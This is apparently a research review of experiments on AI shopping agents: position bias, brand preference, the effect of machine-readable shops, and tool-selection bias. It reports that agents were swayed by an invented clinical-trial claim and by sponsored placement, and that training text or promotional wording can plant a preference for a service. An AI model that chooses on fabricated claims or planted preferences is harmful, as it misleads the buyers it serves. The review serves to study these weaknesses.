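Telling the agent to ignore position helped only a little. In the list version, the weight on first place fell from 2.01 to 1.95 for Claude Sonnet 4 and from 1.08 to 0.74 for GPT-4.1. When a second prompt added that the user was price-sensitive, GPT-4.1's preference for first place fell to 0.04, statistically indistinguishable from zero, and its sensitivity to price roughly quadrupled. Claude Sonnet 4 still clearly preferred the top of the list. The endorsement lost most of its effect on all three models. This suggests that agents rely on position and badges partly because nobody has told them what the buyer wants.

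### Do people do any better?

Position affects human shoppers too, but ACES has none to compare with the agents. *Does Rank Still Matter?* (Wadi and Ma, 2026) compared data on real consumers with 7,000 shopping sessions by five LLMs. The agents searched more extensively than the consumers. Both were less likely to inspect listings further down, but the effect was smaller for the agents. Unlike the consumers, the agents were least likely to inspect listings in the middle. Researchers had already seen LLMs overlook material in the middle of long texts, a pattern called the lost-in-the-middle effect.

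Wadi and Ma also varied reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model works through a problem before it answers. When the agents made their final choice, position mattered mainly at low effort. Higher effort reduced the penalty for middle listings in every model that had one. Allouah and colleagues left reasoning models out of ACES, arguing that shoppers would not want to wait for them, so the large position effects they found may apply less to agents that reason for longer.

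Field data on people may differ from agent sessions in other ways, so it helps to compare people and agents within one experiment. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) gave people and LLMs options in random order and found that position bias was low for most LLMs and higher for people. The smallest and cheapest models may be the exception. Buecheler and colleagues excluded Llama 3.1 8B from their model comparisons because position drove so many of its choices.

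Some evidence suggests that the ACES patterns persisted in models newer than the original three. A poster for *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* names Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview, and describes the same tendencies: position effects that differ by model, a penalty for sponsored products and a reward for endorsed ones. It doesn't give the size of these effects, so one can't tell whether they grew or shrank. These three newer models have since had successors.

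An agent with position bias can read a whole list and still favour items near the top. This differs from first-proposal bias, in which an agent accepts the first offer it receives without waiting for others.

### Products that never sell, and shares that move in an update

Allouah and colleagues also used ACES to measure the market that would result if one model did all the buying. They ran each category 1,000 times, changing only the products' positions. The agents often concentrated their purchases on a few products and never bought others. In the stapler category, they never bought a large retailer's own brand, so the maker's obscurity can't be the reason.

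A model update could also change which products won. During the study, Google replaced a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the final one, and the researchers tested both versions on the same products. The best-selling office lamp changed from a TORCHSTAR model to a SUNMORY one, and the best-selling toilet paper from Cottonelle to Angel Soft. A Fitbit watch and a Kenmore washing machine each lost about 25 percentage points of market share. The preview version was slightly less likely to pick products in the top row, whereas the final version was more likely to pick them.

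A model's behaviour can also change while its name stays the same. When the researchers repeated their tests after about seven weeks, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 behaved much as before, but the weight that Gemini 2.5 Flash gave to the top row had nearly doubled, from 0.34 to 0.66.

Human tastes also change, but rarely all on the same day. A small seller that gets most of its orders through one model might see them collapse without having changed anything, and might have no way to find out why. A large company can withstand a bad month and pay someone to investigate.

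### Rewriting the listing

A seller can respond by rewriting the listing. Allouah and colleagues tested this by having a second AI, GPT-4.1, advise one seller in each category. They first recorded what the buying agent chose in 200 trials, then picked a product at random from those that had sold at least once. They gave GPT-4.1 the shop page, the product's features and the sales of all eight products, and asked it to suggest a new title without inventing features. They then put the new title on the page and repeated the 200 trials with the products in the same positions.

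On average, the new title raised the product's market share by 2.7 percentage points with Claude Sonnet 4, 4.8 with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.6 with GPT-4.1. Most of the rewrites made no detectable difference, but a quarter of the 24 combinations of category and buying model showed statistically significant gains of 9 to 24 points.

The largest gain with GPT-4.1 was for a mousepad by Aothia. Its old title started with a description of it as a leather desk pad protector and scattered "Non-Slip" and "Waterproof" among several other names for the product. The new title gave the size and material first, then put those two features side by side. The mousepad's share rose by 22 points with GPT-4.1, partly by taking share from Amazon's own brand, but by only 5 points with Claude Sonnet 4 and 2 with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

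These results make the 89% preference for GPT-4's product descriptions in the paired-text experiments less worrying for sellers who write their own, because an AI rewrite usually made little difference on a page with prices, ratings and seven competitors. The two tests aren't directly comparable, though. The ACES rewrite changed only the title, and many original titles were already full of keywords. The AI adviser also had sales figures for every competitor, which a small shop would not normally have. The experiment included only products that had already sold, so it didn't test whether a new title could help one that the agents never picked.

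### One known name among nine unknown ones

In ACES, the term θ combines the effects of a product's brand, title and picture, so it can't show how much a famous name alone matters. Chu and Hou (2026) isolated the name in *Incumbent Advantage* by making lists of ten skincare products, one from a real brand such as CeraVe or Paula's Choice and nine from invented brands. They discarded any invented name that returned more than 100 Google results or that the models appeared to recognise. All ten products had the same ingredients, price, 4.5-star rating and 5,000 reviews.

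Researchers asked GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, in English and in Chinese, to recommend one product to a young programmer with oily skin. The real brand won all 670 valid trials, compared with about 10% if the models had chosen at random. Each of these markets would score 1 on the concentration index (HHI), the sum of squared market shares, which is the same score as a monopoly.

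The real brand won even when it was not one the models usually recommend. Before the experiment, Chu and Hou asked the models to name their top five brands in each category. With Chinese prompts, the sunscreen brand EltaMD appeared in at most 20% of the lists, yet it also won every trial. Being recognisable at all may therefore be enough for a brand to beat nine unfamiliar ones.

The known brand also won every valid trial for charging cables (Anker) and AA batteries (Duracell), so the result isn't peculiar to skincare, where buyers can't judge quality in advance and reputation matters a lot.

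This is a clear case of a perfectly readable seller losing for a reason other than quality. The agent saw every offer in the same format, with the same facts, so making the invented brands easier to read would not have helped them.

### How much better must the unknown brand be?

In a second experiment, Chu and Hou paired one real brand with one invented brand. The models chose the real brand in about 97% of trials when both products were good or both were bad, but in only about 3% when the invented brand had clearly better specifications.

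A third experiment gave the invented brand an advantage in one respect at a time, increasing it in small steps. Agents chose the brand 4% to 6% of the time when it had no advantage, but even the smallest advantage changed that share sharply.

| Lead for the invented brand | Wins with the smallest lead tested | Estimated lead needed to win half |
|---|---|---|
| Rating | 64% | 0.075 star |
| Price | 67% | 7.3% discount |
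| Number of reviews | 80% | 1.6 times as many |

The figures in the last column are estimates from a straight line that Chu and Hou drew between the result with no lead and the result with the smallest lead tested. The published rates imply that the smallest leads were about 0.1 star, a 10% discount and twice as many reviews. Nobody tested a 0.075-star lead, and a shop that shows ratings to one decimal place couldn't display it, so it is safer to say that a 0.1-star lead was enough in most cases.

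Results also varied widely between models, which the averages don't show. When the invented brand had the smallest lead in rating, GPT-4o-mini chose it 92% of the time and Gemini 3 Flash 83%, but Claude only 22%. Even with larger leads, Claude never chose it more than about 43% of the time.

Inattention to small differences may explain some of Claude's reluctance. In a simpler ACES test, eight products were identical except that one had a rating 0.1 star higher, and Claude Sonnet 4 failed to choose it 29% of the time. Allouah and colleagues looked at the reasons models gave for such mistakes and found that some had not noticed the difference, while others had dismissed it as insignificant or as a display error. But inattention wouldn't explain why Claude was also not swayed by larger leads in the skincare test.

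In their last test of this kind, Chu and Hou had the models rank ten products while varying brand, specifications and position. The average ranks were as follows, with 1 the best.

| Specifications | Real brand | Invented brand |
|---|---|---|
| High | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Medium | 1.5 | 5.6 |
| Low | 9.6 | 10.0 |

The researchers calculate that specifications explain 82% of the variation in rank, position 6.5% and brand only 1.2%. These percentages depend on how different they made the products. A test that includes very good and very bad products will always find that specifications explain most of the result. Many real products are in the middle, where the brand name still changed a product's rank by about four places out of ten.

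Chu and Hou conclude that the name acts as a tiebreaker. They argue that if the models were penalising unknown names instead of rewarding known ones, an unknown seller would have needed a bigger lead to win. The low thresholds make a strong penalty unlikely, but a mild penalty would look the same as a mild preference for the known brand, and the invented seller would lose the tie either way.

The invented brands were more obscure than a real small seller, which usually has a website and some customers who have written about it. GPT-4o-mini had made up names like "TextureTranquil" and "ExfoTech Systems", and no trace of them existed anywhere else. But every invented brand had 5,000 reviews, far more than most new sellers have.

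### Buying a lead with words

If any sign of quality can break the tie, a seller might try to invent one. Chu and Hou kept the specifications equal and added a sales pitch to the unknown brand's description. The unknown brand won 73% of the choices with a claim that dermatologists had helped to develop the product and that a peer-reviewed trial, which did not exist, had proved it effective. It won 51% with claims about popularity and only 12% with warnings about limited stock, compared with 4% with no pitch. The three models treated the claim about the trial as evidence, but Claude chose the unknown brand only 9% of the time when the claim was more boastful and named a university laboratory and a prize.

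They estimate that the invented trial was worth as much as 0.17 star or a 15% discount by comparing these rates with those in the earlier test. Buecheler and colleagues point out that this estimate is indirect, because the claim and the discount were never tested against each other. Their own price-raising test avoids this problem and values the strongest claims at roughly 13% to 22% of the price, so the two methods give similar answers.

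Popularity claims are a separate problem for small sellers. Buecheler and colleagues also tested Jev, a model that gives the probability of each choice directly instead of writing an answer. It resisted most sales claims but still responded to the strongest popularity claims. One claim tested was "The #1 best-selling model, chosen by over 100,000 customers," which a large company may be able to say truthfully but a new one cannot.

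Chu and Hou then returned to the lists of ten and added the medical claim to more and more of the invented brands' descriptions, while keeping the real brand's description neutral.

| Invented brands making the claim | Choices won by the real brand | Choices won by brands making the claim |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | – |
| 1 | 20% | 80% |
| 3 | 55% | 45% |
| 6 | 75% | 25% |
| All 9 | 94% | 6% |

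The first brand to make the claim took most of the market. As others copied it, the claim no longer set any brand apart, and the models went back to choosing the familiar brand. Chu and Hou compare this to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by making a move that leaves everyone worse off if all make it. Each invented brand does better by making the claim, but when all nine make it, each gets less than 1% of the choices.

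They add that invented brands that did not make the claim while others did won nothing in 1,414 trials, and conclude that those who opt out become invisible. But the invented brands had also won nothing when nobody made any claims, so the result doesn't show that their rivals' claims harmed them. It does show that honest unknown sellers had no way to get picked, while one dishonest seller did. An agent that checked whether the claimed trial existed would remove the advantage, at least for claims that it could look up.

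### Known shops in live search

Experiments with invented brands and pages don't show whether agents behave this way when they search the real web. *Source Preference in the Wild* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 12 models, from older ones such as Llama 3.1 8B to recent ones such as GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.7 Flash. The agents searched for products, hotels and scientific papers, and received up to ten results per search. The researchers compared results from different websites that met the same requirements in the request. They showed each list in several orders so that every result appeared once in each position.

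Every model preferred some websites and avoided others, and the models mostly agreed on which. All 12 preferred Walmart and were between 11 and 25 percentage points more likely to choose its items than comparable items from an average site. Ten models preferred Booking.com, while half avoided Expedia.

A preference for certain sites could outweigh a real difference in quality. Song and colleagues looked at pairs in which one item met one more of the buyer's requirements than the other, and the agent chose exactly one of them. When the worse item came from a preferred site and the better one from an avoided site, the agent typically chose the worse item 68% of the time. When the sites were reversed, it did so 2% of the time. When the model had no clear preference between the two sites, it chose the worse item 19% of the time.

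This is more worrying than a preference that only breaks ties, because the buyer gets a worse product. It also seems to conflict with Chu and Hou's finding that a small lead outweighs a famous name. This may be because their lists gave the same facts about every product, whereas search results often leave some out. Song and colleagues found that missing information can trigger a model's preconceptions about a site. Supplying the information reduced the preference, as did a prompt warning the agent against such preconceptions. Incomplete product data might therefore hurt a small seller in two ways, because the agent can't confirm that the product meets the buyer's needs and fills the gap with assumptions about the seller.

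The items in a pair could have differed in ways that the list of requirements missed, so Song and colleagues also changed the site labels. Every model, in all three kinds of search, chose the same title and description more often under a preferred site's name than under an avoided site's name. The researchers also showed that a model can learn such a preference when the better answers in its training examples come more often from one site. Balancing the examples weakened the preference. Among the Qwen and Llama models in the study, the newer ones had stronger preferences.

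### Fame is not always enough

Agents do not simply favour the biggest sellers and brands. Only two of Song and colleagues' 12 models preferred Target, although it is a large general retailer like Walmart. *Evaluating Brand Retrieval and Ranking in Large Language Model Recommendations* (2026) gave six LLMs only a product category and asked them to recommend brands. The models often left out large, established brands entirely, and showed very little of the bias towards popular items known from older recommendation systems. For cordless drills and hiking jackets, they leaned towards premium brands and neglected mass-market ones. The stapler that did badly in ACES fits this pattern.

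The models often had information about the brands they left out. When the researchers described what a buyer needed, some of those brands appeared in the answers. Telling an ACES agent that the buyer cares about price has a similar effect. A specific request gives less obvious sellers a chance to match it, so the agent relies less on its own associations.

A small retrieval test by Chu and Hou shows that a famous brand can fail to reach the agent. They added a search step that showed the model only the five product descriptions closest in meaning to the buyer's request. The real brand ranked near the bottom, so in the runs without sales claims it never reached the model and never won. When the search step returned all ten products, the real brand again won every time. Commercial search systems are more elaborate and may well give weight to popularity, so the test shows only that a known brand's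 advantage depends on which products the search step returns.

### When a name or a review count is fair evidence

The buyer in the 670 trials lost nothing by choosing the known brand, because the products were the same on every stated point. A company with a long record is also less likely to disappear before paying a refund, and more people would probably have noticed if its sunscreen didn't work. A careful human assistant might make the same choice. The argument is stronger for skincare than for AA batteries, because a bad battery would do the buyer less harm.

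When products are equally good, one person who chooses the known brand has little effect on the market, and other people will choose differently. But if millions of agents all make the same choice every time, an equally good newcomer makes no sales, so it can't earn the reviews and reputation that would lead agents to choose it. Choosing at random between equally good products would let the newcomer build a record and leave the buyer hardly worse off.

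Review counts raise the same problem, and the ACES formula can be used to calculate its size. If a product has a tenth as many reviews as an otherwise identical rival, its odds of being picked are 2.6 times lower with Claude Sonnet 4, 3.2 times lower with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.5 times lower with GPT-4.1. To compensate, the seller would have to cut the price by about 40% to 65%, depending on the model.

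How much of this is justified depends on how many reviews there are to start with. Suppose individual ratings vary by about one star around their average. The uncertainty in an average of *n* ratings is then roughly 1/√*n* stars:

| Number of reviews | Uncertainty in the average rating |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.32 star |
| 100 | 0.10 star |
| 1,000 | 0.03 star |
| 10,000 | 0.01 star |

An agent is right to be wary of a 4.8-star average from ten reviews when a rival has 4.6 stars from a thousand, because the difference could easily be luck. But going from 1,000 reviews to 10,000 adds almost no information about quality. The ACES formula can't show whether agents take this into account, because it assumes that ten times as many reviews has the same effect at any level. The skincare experiments suggest they may not, because the standard listing already had 5,000 reviews and an unknown brand still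 beat a famous one about 80% of the time when its only advantage was having more reviews. In a real shop, the famous brand would usually be the one with thousands more reviews.

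## Website experiments: the same shop in a form agents can read

In the experiments with invented brands, every product came in the same format, so all sellers were equally easy to read. Real shops differ a lot in how easily agents can read them. To measure how much this matters, researchers keep a shop's goods and prices fixed and change how the site presents them to software.

### One shop in two versions

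Elnaffar and Rashidi built two versions of a prototype online shop, with the same products, prices, stock, ratings and checkout. They made four kinds of change to one version to prepare it for AI agents.

| Part of the site | Ordinary version | Agent-ready version |
|---|---|---|
| Product data | Inside the page's JavaScript code | Also in separate data files and labelled fields |
| Labels for software | On some buttons and other elements | On more of them, with explicit identifiers |
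| Product and cart buttons | Visible text | Also the product's ID, name, stock and availability |
| Supporting information | Reviews, stock and basic policies | Also evidence pages, dates and clearer details of what products are for |

GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4 Fast each attempted five tasks ten times on each version, for 300 runs in total. A run could last at most 30 steps and include at most three errors. Two annotators then marked each run as a pass, a partial success or a failure.

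The agents passed 134 of 150 runs (89.3%) on the agent-ready version and 74 of 150 (49.3%) on the ordinary one. Counting partial successes narrows the gap to 91.3% against 78%. On the ordinary version, agents often found the right page or product but left out details or didn't support their conclusions. They also took an average of 9.31 steps there, compared with 6.49 on the agent-ready version. The agent-ready version cut tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and its operator pays for) by 19% to 40%, depending on the model.

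The gains varied widely between tasks. Each percentage in the table comes from 30 runs.

| Task | Typical errors on the ordinary site | Ordinary | Agent-ready | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Stock, product choice or cart | 73.3% | 96.7% | 0.026 |
| 2 | Incomplete product details | 23.3% | 100% | < 0.001 |
| 3 | Partial comparisons | 16.7% | 93.3% | < 0.001 |
| 4 | Wrong product or unmet requirements | 60.0% | 76.7% | 0.267 |
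| 5 | Incomplete reading of shop policies | 73.3% | 80.0% | 0.761 |

The gains in Tasks 4 and 5 were not statistically significant. Tasks 2 and 3 accounted for 46 of the 60 extra passes. Task 4, which required the agent to satisfy several constraints at once and is probably the closest to deciding what to buy, accounted for only five. With so few runs, chance could easily produce a difference of five passes, but the experiment could also easily miss a real difference. The *p*-values may overstate the evidence for the other tasks, because Elnaffar and Rashidi set the models' randomness to zero, so ten attempts at one task could be nearly identical.

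A bigger problem is that the agent-ready shop contained more information and was also better organised. An agent that has to support its answer will do better with an evidence page to cite, however well it can read the rest of the site. Elnaffar and Rashidi didn't test the changes separately, so their results don't show how much of the 40-point gain came from each change.

### Extra labels don't always help

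*Affora* (Gao, 2026) tested several kinds of change separately, using GPT-5.6 Luna and Terra, small and mid-tier OpenAI models, on purpose-built interfaces. The agents completed 46 of 60 attempts on the original interfaces and 45 of 60 after Gao added structured data and the kind of labels screen readers use. They completed all 60 when they had a separate file of instructions, and all 60 when Gao instead rebuilt the interface so that its code showed the available choices and the current state of the task. Affora is Gao's own design system, and Gao also built the test cases, so a perfect score here is less impressive than it looks.

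Gao's results on other people's sites are more informative. In WebShop, a simulated shop often used in research, agents completed 9 of 117 attempts. Rebuilding the pages under Gao's published rules changed nothing, because the rules didn't cover the shop's option buttons, which were hidden in the code. After Gao extended the rules to cover the buttons, agents completed 80 of 117. In another shop, rewriting components that already worked left the result at 7 of 40. Sellers may therefore gain a lot by removing a serious obstacle, but may gain nothing from adding more data to a site that has no such obstacle.

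### Pages, an index or a direct connection

Steiner and colleagues filled their four mock shops with 4,421 offers for computer parts and other electronics, taken from real web data. They set 91 tasks, such as finding every offer for a particular processor, finding the cheapest console that met a description, or completing an order. They tested all four routes into the shops with GPT-4.1, GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4.

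They scored the answers by F1, which combines precision (the share of returned offers that are correct) and recall (the share of correct offers that the agent returns):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If a task has six correct offers and an agent returns three of them plus one wrong offer, its precision is 0.75, its recall is 0.50 and its F1 is 0.60. The "fully correct" column below is stricter and counts only tasks where the agent returned exactly the right offers or reached the right cart or order.

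| How the agent reaches the shop | F1 | Fully correct | Tokens per task | Cost per task | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks through ordinary pages | 0.67 | 57% | 241,000 | $0.52 | 291 s |
| Searches an index of text collected earlier | 0.77 | 68% | 47,000 | $0.10 | 50 s |
| Calls each shop's own search and cart functions (MCP) | 0.75 | 62% | 140,000 | $0.27 | 62 s |
| Sends each shop a plain-language question (NLWeb) | 0.76 | 64% | 71,000 | $0.10 | 53 s |

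Agents were about ten points less accurate with the ordinary pages than with the other routes, and the gaps in cost and time were far larger. The ordinary pages did worse because they require more steps. For a simple search, the agent has to open the site, find the search box, fill it in, submit it and read a whole page of results, whereas the other routes need a single request to the index or to each shop.

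The accuracy gap appeared mainly in two kinds of task. In searches for a precisely specified product, agents using ordinary pages scored 0.77, against 0.90 to 0.92 for the other routes. In filling carts and placing orders, they scored 0.77, against 0.86 to 0.92. For vague requests, they scored 0.63, within the range of the other three routes. They also did about as well as the others at finding the cheapest offer, where a buyer might gain most from a wide search.

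The test changed the search engine as well as the format. Agents on ordinary pages used each shop's own search box, while the others used a search that matched products by meaning. This difference could account for some of the others' lead.

The index did slightly better than the two interfaces that a shop would have to build, which is encouraging for small sellers. But agents using the index still needed special functions to place orders, and on the real web an index can hold old prices. Well-organised data also didn't guarantee that agents would select the right offer. When Steiner and colleagues examined errors by GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, they found that most of the correct offers missed through NLWeb had reached the agent, which then failed to recognise them.

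### When an agent doesn't bother to look

An agent may skip product details that it is able to read. According to de Valois-Franklin and colleagues' summary of Wadi and Ma's *Shopping by algorithm* (2026), agents skip attributes they need, and choose worse as a result, when reading those attributes takes a lot of effort and the buyer's goal is vague. Wadi and Ma attribute the problem to how the shop organises its information.

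Suppose someone asks for "a good tent for Scotland", and one shop gives the waterproof rating only on a separate specifications page. An agent might choose by price and stars without opening that page. If the buyer had asked for a particular rating, the agent would have had a reason to look. A worse choice harms the buyer, but it harms the shop only if the agent doesn't choose that shop's tent, and the summary doesn't cover which sellers the agents passed over.

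### Finishing a task and choosing a seller

None of these experiments shows an agent leaving a shop for a rival because the shop was hard to read. Elnaffar and Rashidi gave their agents only one shop, so an agent that failed there could not switch to another. Steiner and colleagues used four shops, but in each run the agent accessed all four the same way, so none was easier to use than the others. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* makes a similar distinction between most tests of agents, which measure whether they complete a task, and its own mock shop, which isolates the choice of product.

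The same success rates can lead to very different sales, depending on what the agent does after a failure. In a hypothetical example, two shops sell the same item at the same price, and the agent's chance of completing an order is 89% at the readable shop and 49% at the other, figures borrowed from Elnaffar and Rashidi. The agent picks its first shop at random. If it keeps trying at that shop until the order goes through, each shop gets half the sales. If it switches shops after one failure and gives up after two, the readable shop makes the sale 67% of the time and the other shop 27%, while the agent buys nothing in the remaining 6% of cases.

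Sites that are difficult for agents to use could also lead to lost sales when an agent has a limited number of steps. At the average rates in Elnaffar and Rashidi's experiment, a budget of 30 steps would cover four agent-ready shops but only three ordinary ones. An agent might never visit a shop late in the queue because earlier sites used up the budget.

Token costs may also lead agents to favour sellers that machines can read easily. In the test by Steiner and colleagues, ordinary pages cost 42 cents more per task than the index. That hardly matters for a washing machine, but it could exceed any saving on toothpaste. If the company that runs the agent pays for the tokens while the buyer keeps the saving, the company has a reason to make its agent stop searching early or favour shops that are cheap to read.

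*CAVEAT* (2026), a study of how shops steer buying agents, reviewed 200 runs and found that in failed runs, agents often settled for an acceptable product after comparing only a few visible options. In a follow-up test, the researchers moved a worse product to a sponsored slot near the top of the results. Before the move, agents opened its page in 45 of 60 runs and never bought it. Afterwards, they opened it in all 60 and bought it in 48. The test varied position within one shop, so it doesn't measure the effect of an unreadable site. But if agents settle for an acceptable product they find early, a seller whose details take several more clicks to reach could lose sales even if its site causes no errors.

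### The missing head-to-head test

In a direct test, researchers would give the same agent access to two shops, one ordinary and one agent-ready. Both would sell the same products on the same terms and contain the same facts. The researchers would swap which shop is agent-ready, the shops' names and the order in which the agent sees them, so that neither name nor order could explain the result. They would ask the agent to buy a product from whichever shop it judged better, and record every page it read, every error and the final order.

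The agent-ready shop should win half the orders if readability makes no difference. About 200 independent trials would detect a 60–40 split roughly four times in five. The trials should cover many products, because 200 attempts to buy the same kettle would mostly measure how the agent buys that kettle. Varying the step limit and the number of permitted errors would show whether these limits cause the switching. A price test like the one Buecheler and colleagues used for sales claims would show how much extra the agent pays to avoid a difficult site.

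No published study seems to have tested the same shop with and without a form agents can read. The nearest, *AX is the New AEO* (Finder, Elovic and colleagues, 2026), compared 528 real businesses whose sites agents could read easily with 528 whose sites they could not. The study matched the two groups on web traffic, how much information models already had about them and how widely other sites mentioned them. Four agent systems then answered questions about each business's prices, features and setup.

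Two AI judges that weren't told which group a business belonged to both rated 20% of the answers about readable businesses as clear recommendations, compared with 11% of the answers about the other businesses. When agents reached a dead end on a site, they still answered about 99% of the time, using whatever they found elsewhere. In one example, the software company HashiCorp's site blocked an agent twice. The agent searched the web seven times and ended up on two competitors' blogs.

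That comes close to losing a customer, but each question named one business, so the agent never had to choose between sellers. The recommendation score may also reflect how complete an answer is. Agents said they couldn't reach the business in 16% of answers about the less readable group and 4% of answers about the more readable group, and a judge is unlikely to read that as a clear recommendation. Finder and colleagues also didn't match the groups on how much information the businesses published. They work for ora, whose scoring system sorted the businesses into the two groups. They suggest improving a site and measuring it before and after, which would address the difference in content, but the agent still wouldn't have to choose between sellers.

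### Do stronger models close the gap?

A better model might cope with a badly built page, and the experiment by Elnaffar and Rashidi gives some support for this. GPT-4.1 did worst on the ordinary shop and improved by 54 points on the agent-ready one, whereas Grok 4 Fast did best on the ordinary shop and improved by 30. The pattern is less clear in the results from the four mock shops. The table shows F1 scores for an older and a newer model, on ordinary pages and averaged over the other three routes.

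| Task | GPT-4.1, pages | GPT-4.1, other routes | GPT-5, pages | GPT-5, other routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specific product | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.96 |
| Vague request | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.78 | 0.73 |
| Cheapest offer | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Cart and checkout | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.64 | 0.98 |

GPT-5 was much better than GPT-4.1 at searching ordinary pages, but it also did better on the other routes, so the gap between ordinary pages and those routes stayed about the same for specific products. GPT-5 did worse than GPT-4.1 at checkout on ordinary pages, where GPT-4.1 had a perfect score.

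The 2026 evidence is also mixed. Recent models failed in most attempts with Gao's hidden buttons, though Gao tested no frontier models and kept reasoning effort low. In the study by Finder and colleagues, the system running GPT-5.4 read a great deal and was about as accurate when relying on other websites as on the business's own. It still gave readable businesses a clear recommendation 1.8 times as often as the others. None of these website experiments tested the strongest models of late 2026.

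Better models will probably handle more of the clumsy menus and unlabelled buttons, but they can't work out a delivery charge that the seller hasn't published, and some sites will block them however capable they are. Ordinary pages may also remain slower and more expensive to use after the gap in accuracy has closed. GPT-5 nearly matched the best route at finding the cheapest offer, but on ordinary pages each task took 465 seconds and cost 37 cents, compared with 129 seconds and 14 cents through the index.

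## Tool-selection experiments: which online services agents call

Agents choose between online services as well as shops. If someone asks for the weather in Paris, an agent may call an outside weather service. The software that runs the agent gives it a list of services, each with a name, a short description and the input fields it needs, such as a city. The agent picks a service, a step called tool routing, then fills in the fields and gets the answer back. Many providers charge for each call, so the agent's choice determines who gets paid, and the user may never see the list.

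Tool-selection experiments let researchers test which services an agent prefers separately from whether it can read their listings. The agent can already read the listing for every service it is offered, and many of the services do the same job, so researchers can keep the job the same and change only a few words or the order of the list.

Agents usually choose from a shortlist because they can't read everything on offer. *Skill-Composer* (2026) reports that one marketplace for agent skills (packaged instructions for particular tasks) indexes over 4 million files, and that many skills overlap. A search step picks out a few candidates, and most of the experiments start with those.

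### Five services for the same job

For *BiasBusters* (2025), Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues took services from RapidAPI, a marketplace for programming interfaces. They started with a few example services and used software to find others with similar descriptions. GPT-4 then flagged any that couldn't do the same task, and the researchers checked the results by hand. They ended up with ten groups of five services, each group for a single task such as weather forecasting, language identification or geocoding (converting addresses to map coordinates and back).

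GPT-4 wrote 100 requests for each group, and the researchers removed any that favoured one provider. Each model then handled every request five times, with the list rotated so that each service came first once.

If a group has *K* services and the model picks service *i* in a share *P*(*i*) of the trials, the bias is

δ = ½ Σ |*P*(*i*) − 1/*K*|, summed over all *K* services

δ is the share of calls that would have to move to other services to make the split even. If one service gets 60% of the calls and the other four get 10% each, δ = ½ × (0.4 + 4 × 0.1) = 0.4. The researchers used the same formula to measure bias between positions in the list, then averaged the two figures.

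| Model | Bias between services | Bias between positions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.331 | 0.423 | 0.377 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 0.249 | 0.504 | 0.377 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.370 | 0.325 | 0.347 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.365 | 0.306 | 0.335 |
| ToolLLaMA | 0.277 | 0.391 | 0.334 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 0.320 | 0.336 | 0.328 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.330 | 0.168 | 0.249 |

These averages are higher than they look, because even a model that always called the same service would average only 0.4 (0.8 for services and 0 for positions). A model that always called the first service on the list would also average 0.4, with the two scores reversed. GPT-4.1 mini and DeepSeek both averaged close to 0.4.

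The models spread their calls fairly evenly across services for language identification, but in geocoding all the models shown concentrated on one service, and some services got up to ten times as many calls as others. If services are paid per call, that means up to ten times the revenue. The five more capable models also tended to favour the same services, so a service that one model rarely called was unlikely to get many more calls from another.

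An even split is a fair benchmark only if the services are equally good. Blankenstein and colleagues matched them by function, but not by speed, accuracy or price. Preferring a faster geocoder would serve the user, but the agents could judge speed only from the listings and what they had learned in training.

### What explains the favourites

The researchers compared seven features of all 50 services with how often the models chose them. The best predictor was how closely a service's description matched the wording of the requests. The correlation was 0.41 for Qwen and 0.33 for Gemini, but only 0.11 for GPT-4.1 mini, which could easily be chance. The number of promotional words had little effect.

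Together, the seven features explained between 14% and 39% of the variation in choices, depending on the model. Even the lower figure may overstate their explanatory power, because seven features unrelated to the choices would explain about 14% of the variation among 50 services by chance.

Changing the listings gave clearer evidence. When the researchers swapped the descriptions of the most and least popular services in each group, about a third of Gemini's choices shifted. In one group the two services traded places in popularity, but in another the swap had almost no effect. Replacing names with random letters generally had less effect. Replacing the descriptions with nonsense made the models more biased, so they must have been relying on something else, perhaps including associations from training.

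To test the role of training directly, Blankenstein and colleagues further trained a small Qwen model on about 3.5 million tokens of text full of references to one language-identification service. The service's share of calls rose from 0.6% to 12.8%, still below the 20% it would get if calls were split evenly. A service that many people write about online may gain a similar advantage, which a newcomer can't get by improving its listing.

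### Choosing at random among those that fit

In the proposed remedy, a small model, Qwen3 14B, reads the list and returns the services that can do the job, and software then picks one of them at random. For GPT-4.1 mini, this cut the bias between services from 0.338 to 0.108 and the bias between positions in the list from 0.422 to 0.079.

In a separate test with eight candidates per request, more than 99% of the services that the filter kept were suitable. But it also dropped about one in nine suitable services, which then could not be selected. If the filter regularly drops the same tersely described service, that provider is still at a disadvantage.

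Random choice also ignores differences that matter to the buyer, such as price and reliability. The agent should compare services on these first and pick at random only to break a tie.

### Praise and proof

*BiasBusters* used groups of real services whose descriptions differed in many ways at once. For its main tests, *Advertising to Agents* used artificial pairs of listings that differed in one respect, such as a sentence of praise. It tested four kinds of praise: superlatives ("A world-class weather forecast tool"), popularity, endorsements and promises of good results. None of the phrases contained a number or described a capability. Two small OpenAI models, GPT-5.4 nano and GPT-5.4 mini, each had to call one service from every pair, and each pair appeared in both orders.

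The table shows how many percentage points each change added to a service's selection share. The last row compares being listed first with being listed second.

| Change to one listing | GPT-5.4 nano | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Superlative | +31 | +39 |
| Claim of popularity | +18 | +16 |
| Endorsement | +7 | +24 |
| Promise of good results | +6 | +4 |
| All four kinds of praise | +44 | +43 |
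| A checkable specification | +28 | +40 |
| Listed first, with identical text | +72 | +72 |

All four kinds of praise together raised how often nano chose a service from 53% to 96%. The effect was smaller in applications held back for a final test, at 35 percentage points for nano and 31 for mini. No single kind of praise had a statistically clear effect in that test, but it was too small to detect modest effects.

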